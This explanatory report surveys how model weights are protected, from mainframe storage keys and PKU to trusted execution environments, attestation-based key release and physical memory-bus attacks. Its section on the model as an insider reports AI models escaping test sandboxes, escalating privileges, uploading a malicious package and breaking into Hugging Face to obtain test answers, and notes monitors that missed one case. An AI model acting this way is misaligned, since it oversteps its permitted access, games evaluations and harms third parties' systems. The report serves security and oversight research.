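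POE2 still needs carefully written software. Untrusted code that can jump into the compute routine may be able to jump into the middle and skip a check. Sartakov therefore sends every transition through a trusted trampoline of fewer than 100 instructions, which does much the same job as the mainframe's program call. In Sartakov's tests, a one-way transition took about 75 instructions, but the tests ran on Arm's software model of a processor, so the speed on real chips is still unknown.

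Intel has also designed a supervisor version of its keys, PKS, for the kernel's own pages. *Unlimited Lives* described it in 2022 as a feature of future processors. *IskiOS* (2019) had already proposed using the existing user keys inside the kernel. Keys used in the kernel could stop a faulty driver from accidentally reading weights, but hostile kernel code could change the permissions.

All these protection keys require the owner to trust the kernel. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) protects encryption keys inside a program without requiring trust in the software that manages the machine, but it uses Arm's confidential-computing hardware rather than protection keys.

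### Checking the pointer instead of the program

Memory tagging and CHERI, which can look like protection keys, instead check the pointer, the address a program uses to reach its data. Both are mainly defences against programming errors.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and stores another tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. The processor compares the two when the program uses the pointer. This resembles the storage-key check, except that the number comes from the pointer rather than from the running program's status. With only 16 possible tags, a wrong pointer can match by chance, and malicious code can make a pointer with any tag. The tags for one terabyte of weights would take about 31 gigabytes, compared with 214 megabytes for storage keys.

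CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains an address, the limits of the memory it can access, and permissions. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it, and overwriting one with ordinary data makes it invalid. This would stop the over-reads that storage keys miss, because a service using a capability that covers only its answer could not read past the answer and send the caller the weights stored there.

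*Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) compared MTE and CHERI on six database systems. MTE reduced speed by about 10 percent and ran on a commercially available server. CHERI reduced speed by 20 to 60 percent, required much more work to adapt the software, and was available only on research hardware. Data structures that follow many pointers slowed the most. Weights are mostly long arrays with few pointers, so the compute routine would probably lose less speed than a database.

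### When the weights are in accelerator memory

PKU works best for models that run on the CPU, since their weights stay in host memory. Most large models run on GPUs, and the CPU does not check a GPU's reads of GPU memory against PKRU.

For such a model, PKU could protect the staging buffer in host memory while the server loads the weights. Loading took about a minute with ordinary software in the *FlashBoot* tests, and a server may then run for weeks. The key also would not cover the file in the page cache, so the server would have to prevent untrusted code from opening that file.

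Once the weights are in HBM, code in the inference program can have the GPU copy them back into an ordinary buffer. PKU doesn't check that transfer, but it might control which code can request it. Hodor can protect a device's control registers as well as ordinary memory, if those registers are mapped into a program's address space. Hedayati and colleagues mention GPUs among the devices whose software bypasses the kernel for speed, but their experiments used databases and network software. *Safe Sharing of Fast Kernel-Bypass I/O Among Nontrusting Applications* (2025) develops the idea for devices shared by programs that do not trust one another.

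An inference server could protect its GPU library and the GPU's control registers with a key, so that the request parser could not send commands to the GPU. The kernel would also have to stop the parser from opening a new connection to the GPU to reach the weights. The GPU library would become part of the trusted code, and its size makes hidden bugs likely.

Better evidence supports using PKU for the more modest job of protecting the key that decrypts the weights. This key is only a few dozen bytes long, stays in host memory while the server uses it, and needs only a small amount of trusted code. The ERIM experiments on NGINX protected encryption keys of this kind. An owner could use PKU to keep a bug in the request parser from revealing the decryption key, while relying on other mechanisms to protect the weights in HBM.

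## Where does trust in the operating system fail for AI deployments?

Storage keys on a mainframe can keep model weights away from ordinary programs as long as five premises hold:

1. The owner of the data controls the operating system.
2. The privileged code is small and stable enough to vet.
3. The administrators are trustworthy.
4. The machine is physically safe.
5. The processor or an I/O channel sees every access to the data.

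The list is an inference from how z/OS works and from IBM's integrity statement, which does not cover programs the customer has authorized. A bank with a mainframe in its own building can meet the premises reasonably well, although the number of authorized programs on a large z/OS system already makes the second harder to meet. All of the premises are harder to meet in AI deployments.

### When somebody else runs the kernel

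Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under tight control, as Jain and colleagues point out, while inference often runs on rented accelerators, in shared data centers and at many sites. The weights also stay the same for millions of requests, so an attacker who fails today can try again next month. Who controls the operating system depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who runs the lowest layer of system software | Who can touch the machine |
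| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own data center | The developer | The developer's staff |
| A rented virtual machine | The cloud company, which runs the hypervisor | The cloud company's staff |
| A customer's premises | The customer | The customer's staff |

Suppose a developer rents a virtual machine and installs a hardened kernel in it. The kernel can isolate the inference program from everything else in that virtual machine. But without special hardware, the hypervisor underneath can still read the weights, and storage keys would not help because the hypervisor could change them.

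The cloud company's staff may be able to obtain the weights without reading memory directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to the control plane, the administration interfaces through which a cloud company can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure its customers' machines. A duplicate that included a machine's memory would also include the weights. Amazon designed its Nitro System to prevent operators from accessing customers' data and put this guarantee in its service terms, and a third party reviewed the design. Outsiders still find such controls difficult to verify. The developer no longer has to trust individual operators, but it must still trust the cloud company's design and contract.

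The first premise does not hold on customer-owned machines, because the customer has root, chooses the kernel and can install a modified GPU driver. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that a privileged host may be able to read or alter decrypted weights unless confidential computing protects the whole path to the accelerator. Some of these machines also run without a network connection, so the model's owner cannot monitor them for theft or revoke access afterwards.

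On z/OS, the site that runs the machine decides which programs get authority over all other programs' memory. In an AI deployment, this rule would give control to the wrong party. A customer running the machine could authorize a program that copies out the developer's weights, and the program would not break any operating system rule.

Companies that install models on customers' machines treat the customer as a counterparty. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the two sides agree in advance on the signed software, the permitted network connections, the logging rules and the evidence a machine must provide before it receives the key to the weights. Neither side needs unrestricted access to the other's source code, although a high-security deployment may still need source review or an outside audit.

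### Privileged code that changes too fast

Mainframe customers change their systems slowly and deliberately. According to IBM's *z/OS system installation and maintenance*, system programmers spend much of their time planning changes and assessing the risks, and they pay particular attention to how they would undo each change. IBM's stated reason is availability, but these habits also give people time to examine privileged code. IBM also tells customers to ensure that no two modules in the authorized libraries have the same name, because someone could mix them up, by accident or on purpose.

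An inference server's privileged code includes the kernel, the GPU driver and the container tools, and much of it needs frequent updates to support new GPUs and models. An owner who installs each update immediately gives control of the machine to code that nobody on staff has examined, but waiting leaves known flaws unpatched, such as those in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Mainframe customers face the same choice less often.

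The amount of code is also a problem. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, puts the codebases of leading AI developers at up to billions of lines. That figure comes from an article about Google's company-wide repository, so a single inference server runs only a small part of that code. The security of the weights depends on how much of the code runs with kernel privileges, because one kernel module can disable or bypass the isolation that another provides, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. A flaw in the GPU driver could therefore expose the weights even if the module guarding them is excellent.

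Hardware isolation reduces the amount of software that must be trusted, but much still remains. Gekker and colleagues estimate that even the most advanced deployments of trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) concludes that developers who want to reach SL5 must radically simplify their systems.

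In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the machines that have direct access to protected weights into isolated groups called weight enclaves. Only software that the developer has tested and signed could run there. They would also ban interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher couldn't open a session on one of these machines to try something out. The enclave's list of approved software resembles IBM's list of authorized libraries, but it is stricter because it controls which programs can run at all, not just which can get special privileges.

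### Insiders with root

Somebody needs root to install drivers and investigate failing GPUs, and on most systems that person can also read the inference program's memory and alter the logs kept on that machine.

In a recent insider case that did not involve weights, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room, according to Tucker (2026) in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. The charge has yet to be tested in court. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers took the case as evidence that employees' access needs tighter controls. Thiergart describes an earlier case in which a Google engineer left with more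 than 500 documents about chip design.

Better background checks would help, but private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart argues that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. The SL5 draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for its purposes.

Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on protected models or on the keys that encrypt them. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. The approval system has to be somewhere no single administrator can reach. If it is an ordinary program on the inference server, anyone with root can bypass it and read the weights.

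### What happens outside the kernel's control

A kernel enforces its rules only while it is running. Someone who can open the machine may be able to start it with a different kernel or attach a probe to its memory. Mainframes usually stand in guarded rooms, but Microsoft lists factories, vehicles, hospitals and shops among the places where customers run AI models. Even in a guarded data center, repair staff have a legitimate reason to touch the hardware. Physical attacks also threaten trusted execution environments, so adding hardware isolation does not restore the fourth premise by itself.

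The fifth premise fails on every server that keeps its weights on a GPU. GPUs read HBM and exchange data over their own links without involving the main processor, so the processor never checks those accesses. The SL5 draft therefore calls for accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever software the host is running.

### Why a single copy is enough

After a security failure, a bank can correct altered account balances from its backups and logs, and it can replace stolen passwords. But a developer can't undo the theft of model weights, because the thief's copy works without the developer. Stolen customer records are just as hard to get back, but weights are also a working product. The thief can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it, and Jain and colleagues describe the added cost of doing so as negligible.

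If the weights are stolen, the developer also loses its influence over how people use the model. Many safeguards are in the weights, so thieves could remove them with further training and pass on an unrestricted version, as Gekker and colleagues warn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely.

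An attacker needs only one copy of the weights, so every machine that holds them must keep them secret. Suppose a developer serves a model from 100 sites, and each site independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one site leaks them within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real sites are not independent, since many run the same kernel. This correlation can lower the chance of at least one leak, but one flaw may expose all 100 sites at once.

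Even a brief kernel compromise can be enough to expose the weights, because a terabyte can leave over a fast network line in minutes. Limits on outgoing bandwidth can make the transfer take longer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a capable state would try to leave no trace, and a victim might not tell anyone. Developers may also invest too little in preventing theft because they would bear only part of the harm, an argument Nevo makes about compromised AI systems in general.

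### AI and the search for software flaws

An owner who trusts a kernel relies on defenders to find and fix its flaws before an attacker can use them. AI has made that reliance riskier. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system.

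Several of their results bear directly on the layers that protect weights:

- On Linux, the model combined two to four flaws to turn an ordinary account into root. It did this in nearly a dozen cases.
- On FreeBSD, another operating system, it exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave root to anyone who could reach a file-sharing service over the network.
- In a program that runs virtual machines, it found a flaw that let a guest write into the host program's memory. It could not turn this flaw into a working attack.
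- It also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defenses stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

The search, a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. That is twice the budget RAND assigns to a lone professional (OC2) but 2 percent of the budget for a criminal group (OC3). Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning. RAND assumes that money and expertise limit what each class of attacker can do, so a criminal group with such a model may now be able to do some of what RAND expected only states to do.

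The evidence for a leap in Mythos Preview's abilities is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

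The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organizations, serious flaws recorded in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, modestly better again at cyber tasks.

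For kernels, the ability to exploit flaws is the more worrying of the two. Many defenses work by making an attack tedious, and Carlini and colleagues expect these to weaken because a model can work through tedious steps quickly, while hard barriers hold up better. A storage key is a hard barrier to an unauthorized program, but the authorized services around it are ordinary software, and a model can search them for confused deputies. IBM's confidentiality about z/OS flaws may also protect less than it used to, because Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and find flaws in closed-source operating systems.

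The same tools help the people who maintain kernels. Anthropic (2026) gave early access to the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together maintain much of the privileged software on inference servers. The best evidence for the defenders comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer library and one of the most heavily audited. After its maintainers had used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. Thorough searching can apparently leave few flaws for the next model to find, though curl is far smaller than the Linux kernel and its code changes less.

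A fix also protects only the servers that install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. An owner who spends a month vetting each kernel update now takes a larger risk than before, which makes the mainframe's slow change control harder to copy. The researchers expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime.

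### The model as an insider

Mainframe security treats data, such as a customer database, as passive and unable to move itself off the machine. Model weights are also only numbers, but a developer can connect the model they define to tools that run commands, write code and manage servers.

A chatbot without tools uses its weights to compute every answer but can't read them, because it only produces text, which doesn't give it access to memory. The risk begins when software acts on that text. If a model's commands run on a machine that holds its weights, the operating system has to keep those commands away from the weights. A developer who lets the model administer the servers gives it the same access a human administrator would have.

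Thiergart argues for treating AI models as a new type of insider that may act with more autonomy than existing insider programs have had to handle. The SL5 draft still lacks measures specific to models that may try to copy themselves out, but Thiergart and colleagues say that its defenses against states overlap substantially with those this threat would require. For example, the draft lets models run research experiments only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves.

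In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

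The models in these cases were trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and none stole weights. Anthropic found no other goals and no attempt to hide the models' actions. It attributed the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, as is usual in such tests.

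Because of the mistake with the connection, the Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of whether a model can break through a barrier than a case at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its models had been working in an isolated test environment without direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to that environment, gained further privileges and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. The models weren't seeking weights, but they crossed several software barriers on a network that OpenAI controlled.

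Monitoring may catch a model that does this. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. Other monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Developers who rely on a kernel to contain a model should therefore assume that the model may try to bypass it, even if its task doesn't involve the weights.

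### When trusting the operating system is reasonable

Some developers may still have good reason to trust their kernel. A developer might own its data center and run only one model on each inference server. It might also share no GPUs with customers, remove every driver and service it doesn't need, and give the model no tools on those machines. This developer would control the operating system and the building, and it would have far less privileged code to examine than a cloud company does. The processor's checks still wouldn't cover the GPU's memory, but the developer would also control the driver that manages that memory.

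Such a system may well be good enough against hobbyists, lone professionals and most criminal groups. RAND rejects software assurances only from SL4 upward, where states back the attackers. Nevo also considers protection against the overwhelming majority of attackers a worthwhile goal in itself, with SL5 as an option for systems that need it.

Many developers may have more urgent improvements to make than hardware isolation. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A developer in that position would probably gain more from deleting spare copies, installing fixes quickly and reducing the number of people with root access.

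The argument is weakest against insiders, whom RAND already includes in OC3. A smaller kernel has fewer flaws, but it gives root just as much power, so an administrator can still log in and copy the weights. The developer could make this harder by building servers that accept no interactive logins and run only software that two people have approved. An administrator would then need an accomplice or a flaw in the system.

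## How can hardware keep the operating system out?

Some processors can run a virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, gives it memory and decides when it runs, but the owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor with the weights. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and IBM's Secure Execution for Linux are trusted execution environments (TEEs) that work this way.

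These TEEs keep out the host's system software, but the guest's own kernel stays inside the protected area with the weights. Intel's older SGX protects only part of a single program, so it keeps out every kernel. The main weakness of Intel's and AMD's TEEs is physical access. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers broke them with equipment costing $10 to about $1,000.

### How encryption hides the guest's memory

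AMD's chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which generates an encryption key for each protected guest. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), it loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the memory modules. The hypervisor cannot read the key there. Memory accesses then work like this:

1. The hardware attaches the guest's identifying number to every access the guest makes.
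2. When the guest writes to private memory, the memory controller looks up the key for that number and encrypts the data before it leaves the chip.
3. When the guest reads the data back, the controller decrypts it with the same key.
4. When the hypervisor reads the same location, it gets encrypted data.

The data is unencrypted only inside the chip, in its registers and caches. Registers can hold pieces of the weights or of an encryption key, so the hardware also encrypts the guest's saved registers whenever the guest pauses. AMD's first version, SEV, left the saved registers unencrypted.

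A guest still has to exchange data with the hypervisor and ordinary devices, so it can mark some pages as shared. The hypervisor can read these pages, so an inference program must encrypt any weights it puts there.

### How ownership checks stop tampering

Encryption alone does not protect integrity, because the hypervisor still controls which real page the guest gets for each address. It could swap one page of weights for another, restore an old copy, or overwrite a page with random data. Asad and colleagues list published attacks of this kind on AMD's earlier versions.

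SEV-SNP prevents them with the Reverse Map Table. The table has one 16-byte entry for each 4-kilobyte page of real memory, the same block size that mainframe storage keys use. For one terabyte of weights, the entries take up about 3.9 gigabytes, compared with 214 megabytes for storage keys. Each entry records which guest owns the page, at what address the guest should see it, and whether the guest has accepted it. For private pages, the check is roughly this:

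```
check(access, page, requester):
    entry = reverse_map_table[page]
    if requester == HYPERVISOR:
        if access == WRITE and entry.owner is a guest:
            raise a fault
        allow                  # a read returns encrypted data
    if entry.owner != requester
       or entry.guest_address != address_the_guest_used
       or entry.accepted == 0:
        raise a fault
    allow
```

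Suppose the hypervisor wants to replace a page of weights without the guest noticing:

1. The guest keeps the weights at its address A, which leads to real page X. The entry for X names the guest and address A, and the guest has accepted the page.
2. The hypervisor assigns real page Y to the same guest at the same address, then changes its translation tables so that A leads to Y. Whenever the hypervisor changes an entry, the hardware clears the "accepted" bit.
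3. The guest reads address A. The owner and address match, but the guest has not accepted page Y, so the hardware raises a fault inside the guest.
4. The guest has already accepted a page at A, so the fault means that the hypervisor has changed the page. The guest should stop. If it accepted the new page, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y unnoticed.

On z/OS, the operating system can set storage keys without approval from any other component, but under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor's assignment of memory to a guest takes effect only after the guest accepts it.

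The IOMMU also checks the table on each DMA transfer and blocks ordinary devices from a guest's private pages. Like mainframe keys, SEV-SNP therefore applies one set of rules to both programs and devices, which is an advantage over an ordinary server. Newer AMD chips can give a device access to private memory after the guest has checked the device's identity and firmware.

SEV-SNP can also divide a guest internally. It has four privilege levels, and each page's table entry lists what each level may do with that page. A small security module can run at the highest level and keep memory that the guest's kernel cannot read. The owner of the weights could store their decryption key in that memory. But the inference program still needs the decrypted weights, and the guest's kernel can normally read whatever the program can.

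### Why AMD uses both encryption and access control

Storage keys only control access. The weights are unencrypted in memory, so anyone who gets around the check, whether with key 0 or with a probe on the memory modules, can read them. If the weights are encrypted, that attacker gets only encrypted data, but can then target the encryption key.

AMD's design encrypts guests' memory to keep the hypervisor from reading their data, and uses access control to stop it from writing to that memory. But the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted data, so a hypervisor that watched a page could see when a value changed back to an earlier one. Researchers used such patterns to infer guests' secrets. AMD then added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted data, so newer chips use access control against reads as well.

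### IBM Secure Execution

IBM introduced Secure Execution for Linux in 2020, on its z15 and LinuxONE III machines. It protects Linux guests from KVM, the hypervisor that runs them. A firmware layer called the ultravisor handles the jobs that would otherwise require KVM to access a guest's memory or registers.

1. The owner encrypts the guest's boot image, which contains its kernel and start-up files, and adds a header that only chosen machines can open. The owner makes this header with each machine's public key.
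2. The hypervisor loads the encrypted image and asks the ultravisor to start the guest.
3. The ultravisor opens the header with the machine's private key, which the hypervisor cannot obtain. It then secures the guest's memory, decrypts the image and checks that nobody has altered it.
4. While the guest runs, the hardware raises an exception if the hypervisor tries to access a secure page.
5. If the hypervisor needs to move a secure page to disk, the ultravisor encrypts the page first. It keeps a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, to check the page when it returns.

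The check on secure pages is separate from the storage-key check, so even a hypervisor running under key 0 fails it. IBM's design relies more on access control than AMD's, since the ultravisor encrypts a page when it gives the hypervisor access to it.

| | Storage keys on z/OS | AMD SEV-SNP | IBM Secure Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the most privileged host software gets when it reads a protected page | The data, under key 0 | Encrypted data, or nothing useful with ciphertext hiding | An exception, or encrypted data if the ultravisor has exported the page |
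| Who can open a page to others | The operating system and authorized programs | The guest | The guest |
| What the owner must still trust | The hardware, operating system, authorized programs and administrators | AMD's chip and firmware, and the guest's software | IBM's hardware and ultravisor, and the guest's software |

Secure Execution removes the hypervisor and its administrators from the trusted computing base, but the guest's kernel remains in it. It applies only to Linux guests, so a z/OS customer must still trust every authorized program. An owner of model weights could put their decryption key inside the guest's encrypted boot image. Only machines the owner had chosen could then start the guest and obtain the key, even if somebody else administered them.

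### Proving what a guest is running

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the hypervisor starts the guest with malicious software already inside. SEV-SNP therefore measures the guest as it starts. For each page that the hypervisor loads, the AMD Secure Processor updates a running digest:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a hash function that produces a 48-byte digest. Each step includes the previous digest, so changing one byte or loading two pages in a different order changes the final digest. At startup, the digest typically covers the firmware, kernel, initial files and kernel settings.

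The digest doesn't cover anything the guest loads later from a disk or network, which would usually include the inference program. The measured part must contain a hash of the approved disk contents, and the kernel must check the disk against it. Otherwise an attacker could replace the inference program without changing the digest.

The guest can then request an attestation report, a signed statement of what the hardware measured. It contains the digest, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the guest chooses. The signing key is specific to the chip and its firmware version, and AMD publishes a certificate for it.

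The receiver of a report first checks AMD's certificates and the signature, then compares the contents with the expected values. A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware made the report. The receiver can require the guest to put a fresh random number in the 64 bytes, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The guest can also include a hash of its own public key, so the receiver knows which key belongs to the measured guest.

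The owner must be able to rebuild the software exactly to know what digest to expect. A timestamp inside one program is enough to change the digest. This favors the fixed, simple software that people aiming for SL5 recommend.

Attestation identifies software but can't show that it is safe. A vulnerable inference program still has a valid digest, and the digest doesn't change if somebody exploits the program after it starts. The digest would not reveal an intruder who got in through the serving software, as at NEAR AI. Asad and colleagues say the same general design applies to Intel TDX, with different names and firmware interfaces.

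### Releasing the key to the weights

Attestation lets an owner send encrypted weights to an untrusted machine and hold back the decryption key until the machine proves what it is running. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, demonstrate this for an AI model in an Intel TDX guest:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key management system. The encrypted file can then travel over untrusted networks and disks.
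2. The guest starts and creates a pair of RSA keys. The private key stays in the guest's protected memory.
3. The guest obtains signed evidence that contains its measurements and its public key.
4. A verification service, which Intel runs in this example, checks the evidence and returns a signed token.
5. The guest sends the token to a key broker, which compares the values in it with the owner's policy. The policy might require a certain version of the inference program and up-to-date firmware.
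6. If the values match, the broker requests the key to the weights from the key management system, which applies a policy of its own.
7. The broker encrypts that key so that only the guest's private key can unlock it.
8. The guest unlocks the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The hypervisor may carry every message in this exchange, but it can't read the key. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the signed evidence includes the guest's.

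Whoever controls the broker's policy now has some of the power that the kernel had on an ordinary server. If the owner writes the policy but the customer runs the broker, the owner gains little, because the customer could change the policy or take the key. The policy and the key should both be kept where the host's administrators cannot reach them.

This procedure also falls short of what RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND wants the TEE itself to generate and store the key to the weights. In the NIST example, the key also exists in a key management system outside the TEE, so an attacker who breaks into that system needs only the encrypted file to recover the weights. RAND also wants auditors to check that the code inside the TEE uses the weights only as the AI workload requires.

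### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this kind of key release. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

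The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must provide. Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The broker stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Without this step, an attacker could write a lenient manifest, sign it with other keys and present it as valid.

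When an inference server asks for the key to the weights, the broker sends it a single-use challenge. The server returns evidence from its processor and, if the manifest requires it, from its GPU. The evidence includes the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key to the weights with that public key. Someone who forwards another machine's evidence would receive an encrypted key they could not decrypt.

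The standard also requires the server to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop answering requests and erase the key. Erasing the key would not remove weights the server had already decrypted, and the renewal depends on the server's software behaving as designed. The owner therefore has to check the inference program for any function that could export the weights, because an approved program can still use all its functions inside the TEE.

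The public example shows that the decision logic works, which was probably the easiest part to get right. Siddique ran it with two measurements, and the broker released the key for the approved one and refused it for the other, which wasn't listed in the manifest. But the evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the broker and the server's logic ran in one ordinary Python process, with no TEE and no model. The 91 public tests likewise check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

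OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence, though it comes from the company promoting the standard. The tests don't cover what a customer with tools could do to the machine, which is the main threat to a model on the customer's premises.

### Attacks on the memory modules

The four best-known physical attacks all target the connection between the processor and its memory modules.

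BadRAM, from December 2024, exploits a small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. An attacker changes the chip so that it reports more memory than the module has, which gives some of the memory two addresses. AMD's ownership checks protect the guest's address, but the attacker can reach the same data through the other one. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) used the attack to break SEV-SNP's attestation. They needed access to the module only once and put the cost at about $10.

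AMD could fix this flaw, and its chips now check at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory and record the result in the attestation report. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw's severity as medium. It adds that a privileged attacker can exploit the flaw without touching the machine if the memory module doesn't comply with the standard, so an owner can't always separate physical attacks from software attacks.

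Battering RAM (2025) gets past the start-up check with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the attack, says the board costs less than 50 euros and that the attack leaves no trace. The researchers extracted sensitive data from Intel and AMD servers.

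WireTap (2025) uses an interposer to passively record the encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted the key that a machine uses to sign its attestations. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the extraction took no more than 45 minutes.

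WireTap and Battering RAM both work on DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on WireTap, extended that attack to the newer DDR5. They built their equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal analyzer, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. By RAND's figures, this lowers the budget needed for the equipment from a criminal group's to a lone hobbyist's, although designing the attack took much more skill.

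| Attack | Equipment and cost | What it affected | What the researchers achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM | Altered memory module, about $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Broke attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer, under 50 euros | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirected protected addresses and extracted sensitive data |
| WireTap | DDR4 interposer and analyzer, about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
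| TEE.fail | DDR5 interposer and analyzer, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD guest |

### How listening to encrypted memory reveals a key

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same cause, deterministic encryption. Writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognize a repeated value without being able to decrypt it.

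Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key that signs Intel's attestations. To make a signature, the program generates a secret number *k* and uses it in a long elliptic-curve calculation. To save time, it first fills a table with results for every possible short group of bits, then looks up the entries it needs as it works through *k*.

1. The attacker records the encrypted data as the program fills the table, and builds a dictionary that links each encrypted value to an entry.
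2. As the program uses an entry, the attacker records the encrypted data again and looks it up in the dictionary. The match reveals the next few bits of *k*.
3. After all the lookups, the attacker knows the whole of *k*.

A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) modulo a known number, where *h* comes from the signed message and *d* is the private key. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate *d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹, so one signature was enough to recover the key.

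The attack also requires control of the host's kernel. Intel's server needs at least eight memory modules for TDX, but the researchers' equipment could monitor only one channel of one module, so they modified the kernel to place the data they wanted to observe there. A customer who owns the machine can do this, but a repair technician without root access would need help.

AMD's ciphertext hiding did not stop the attack, because it hides encrypted data from software but not from a probe on the memory connection. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption of existing processors with an update. Its earlier SGX chips for personal computers used stronger encryption that varied with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that variation in its server chips so that they could protect as much as a terabyte, and large models need the space.

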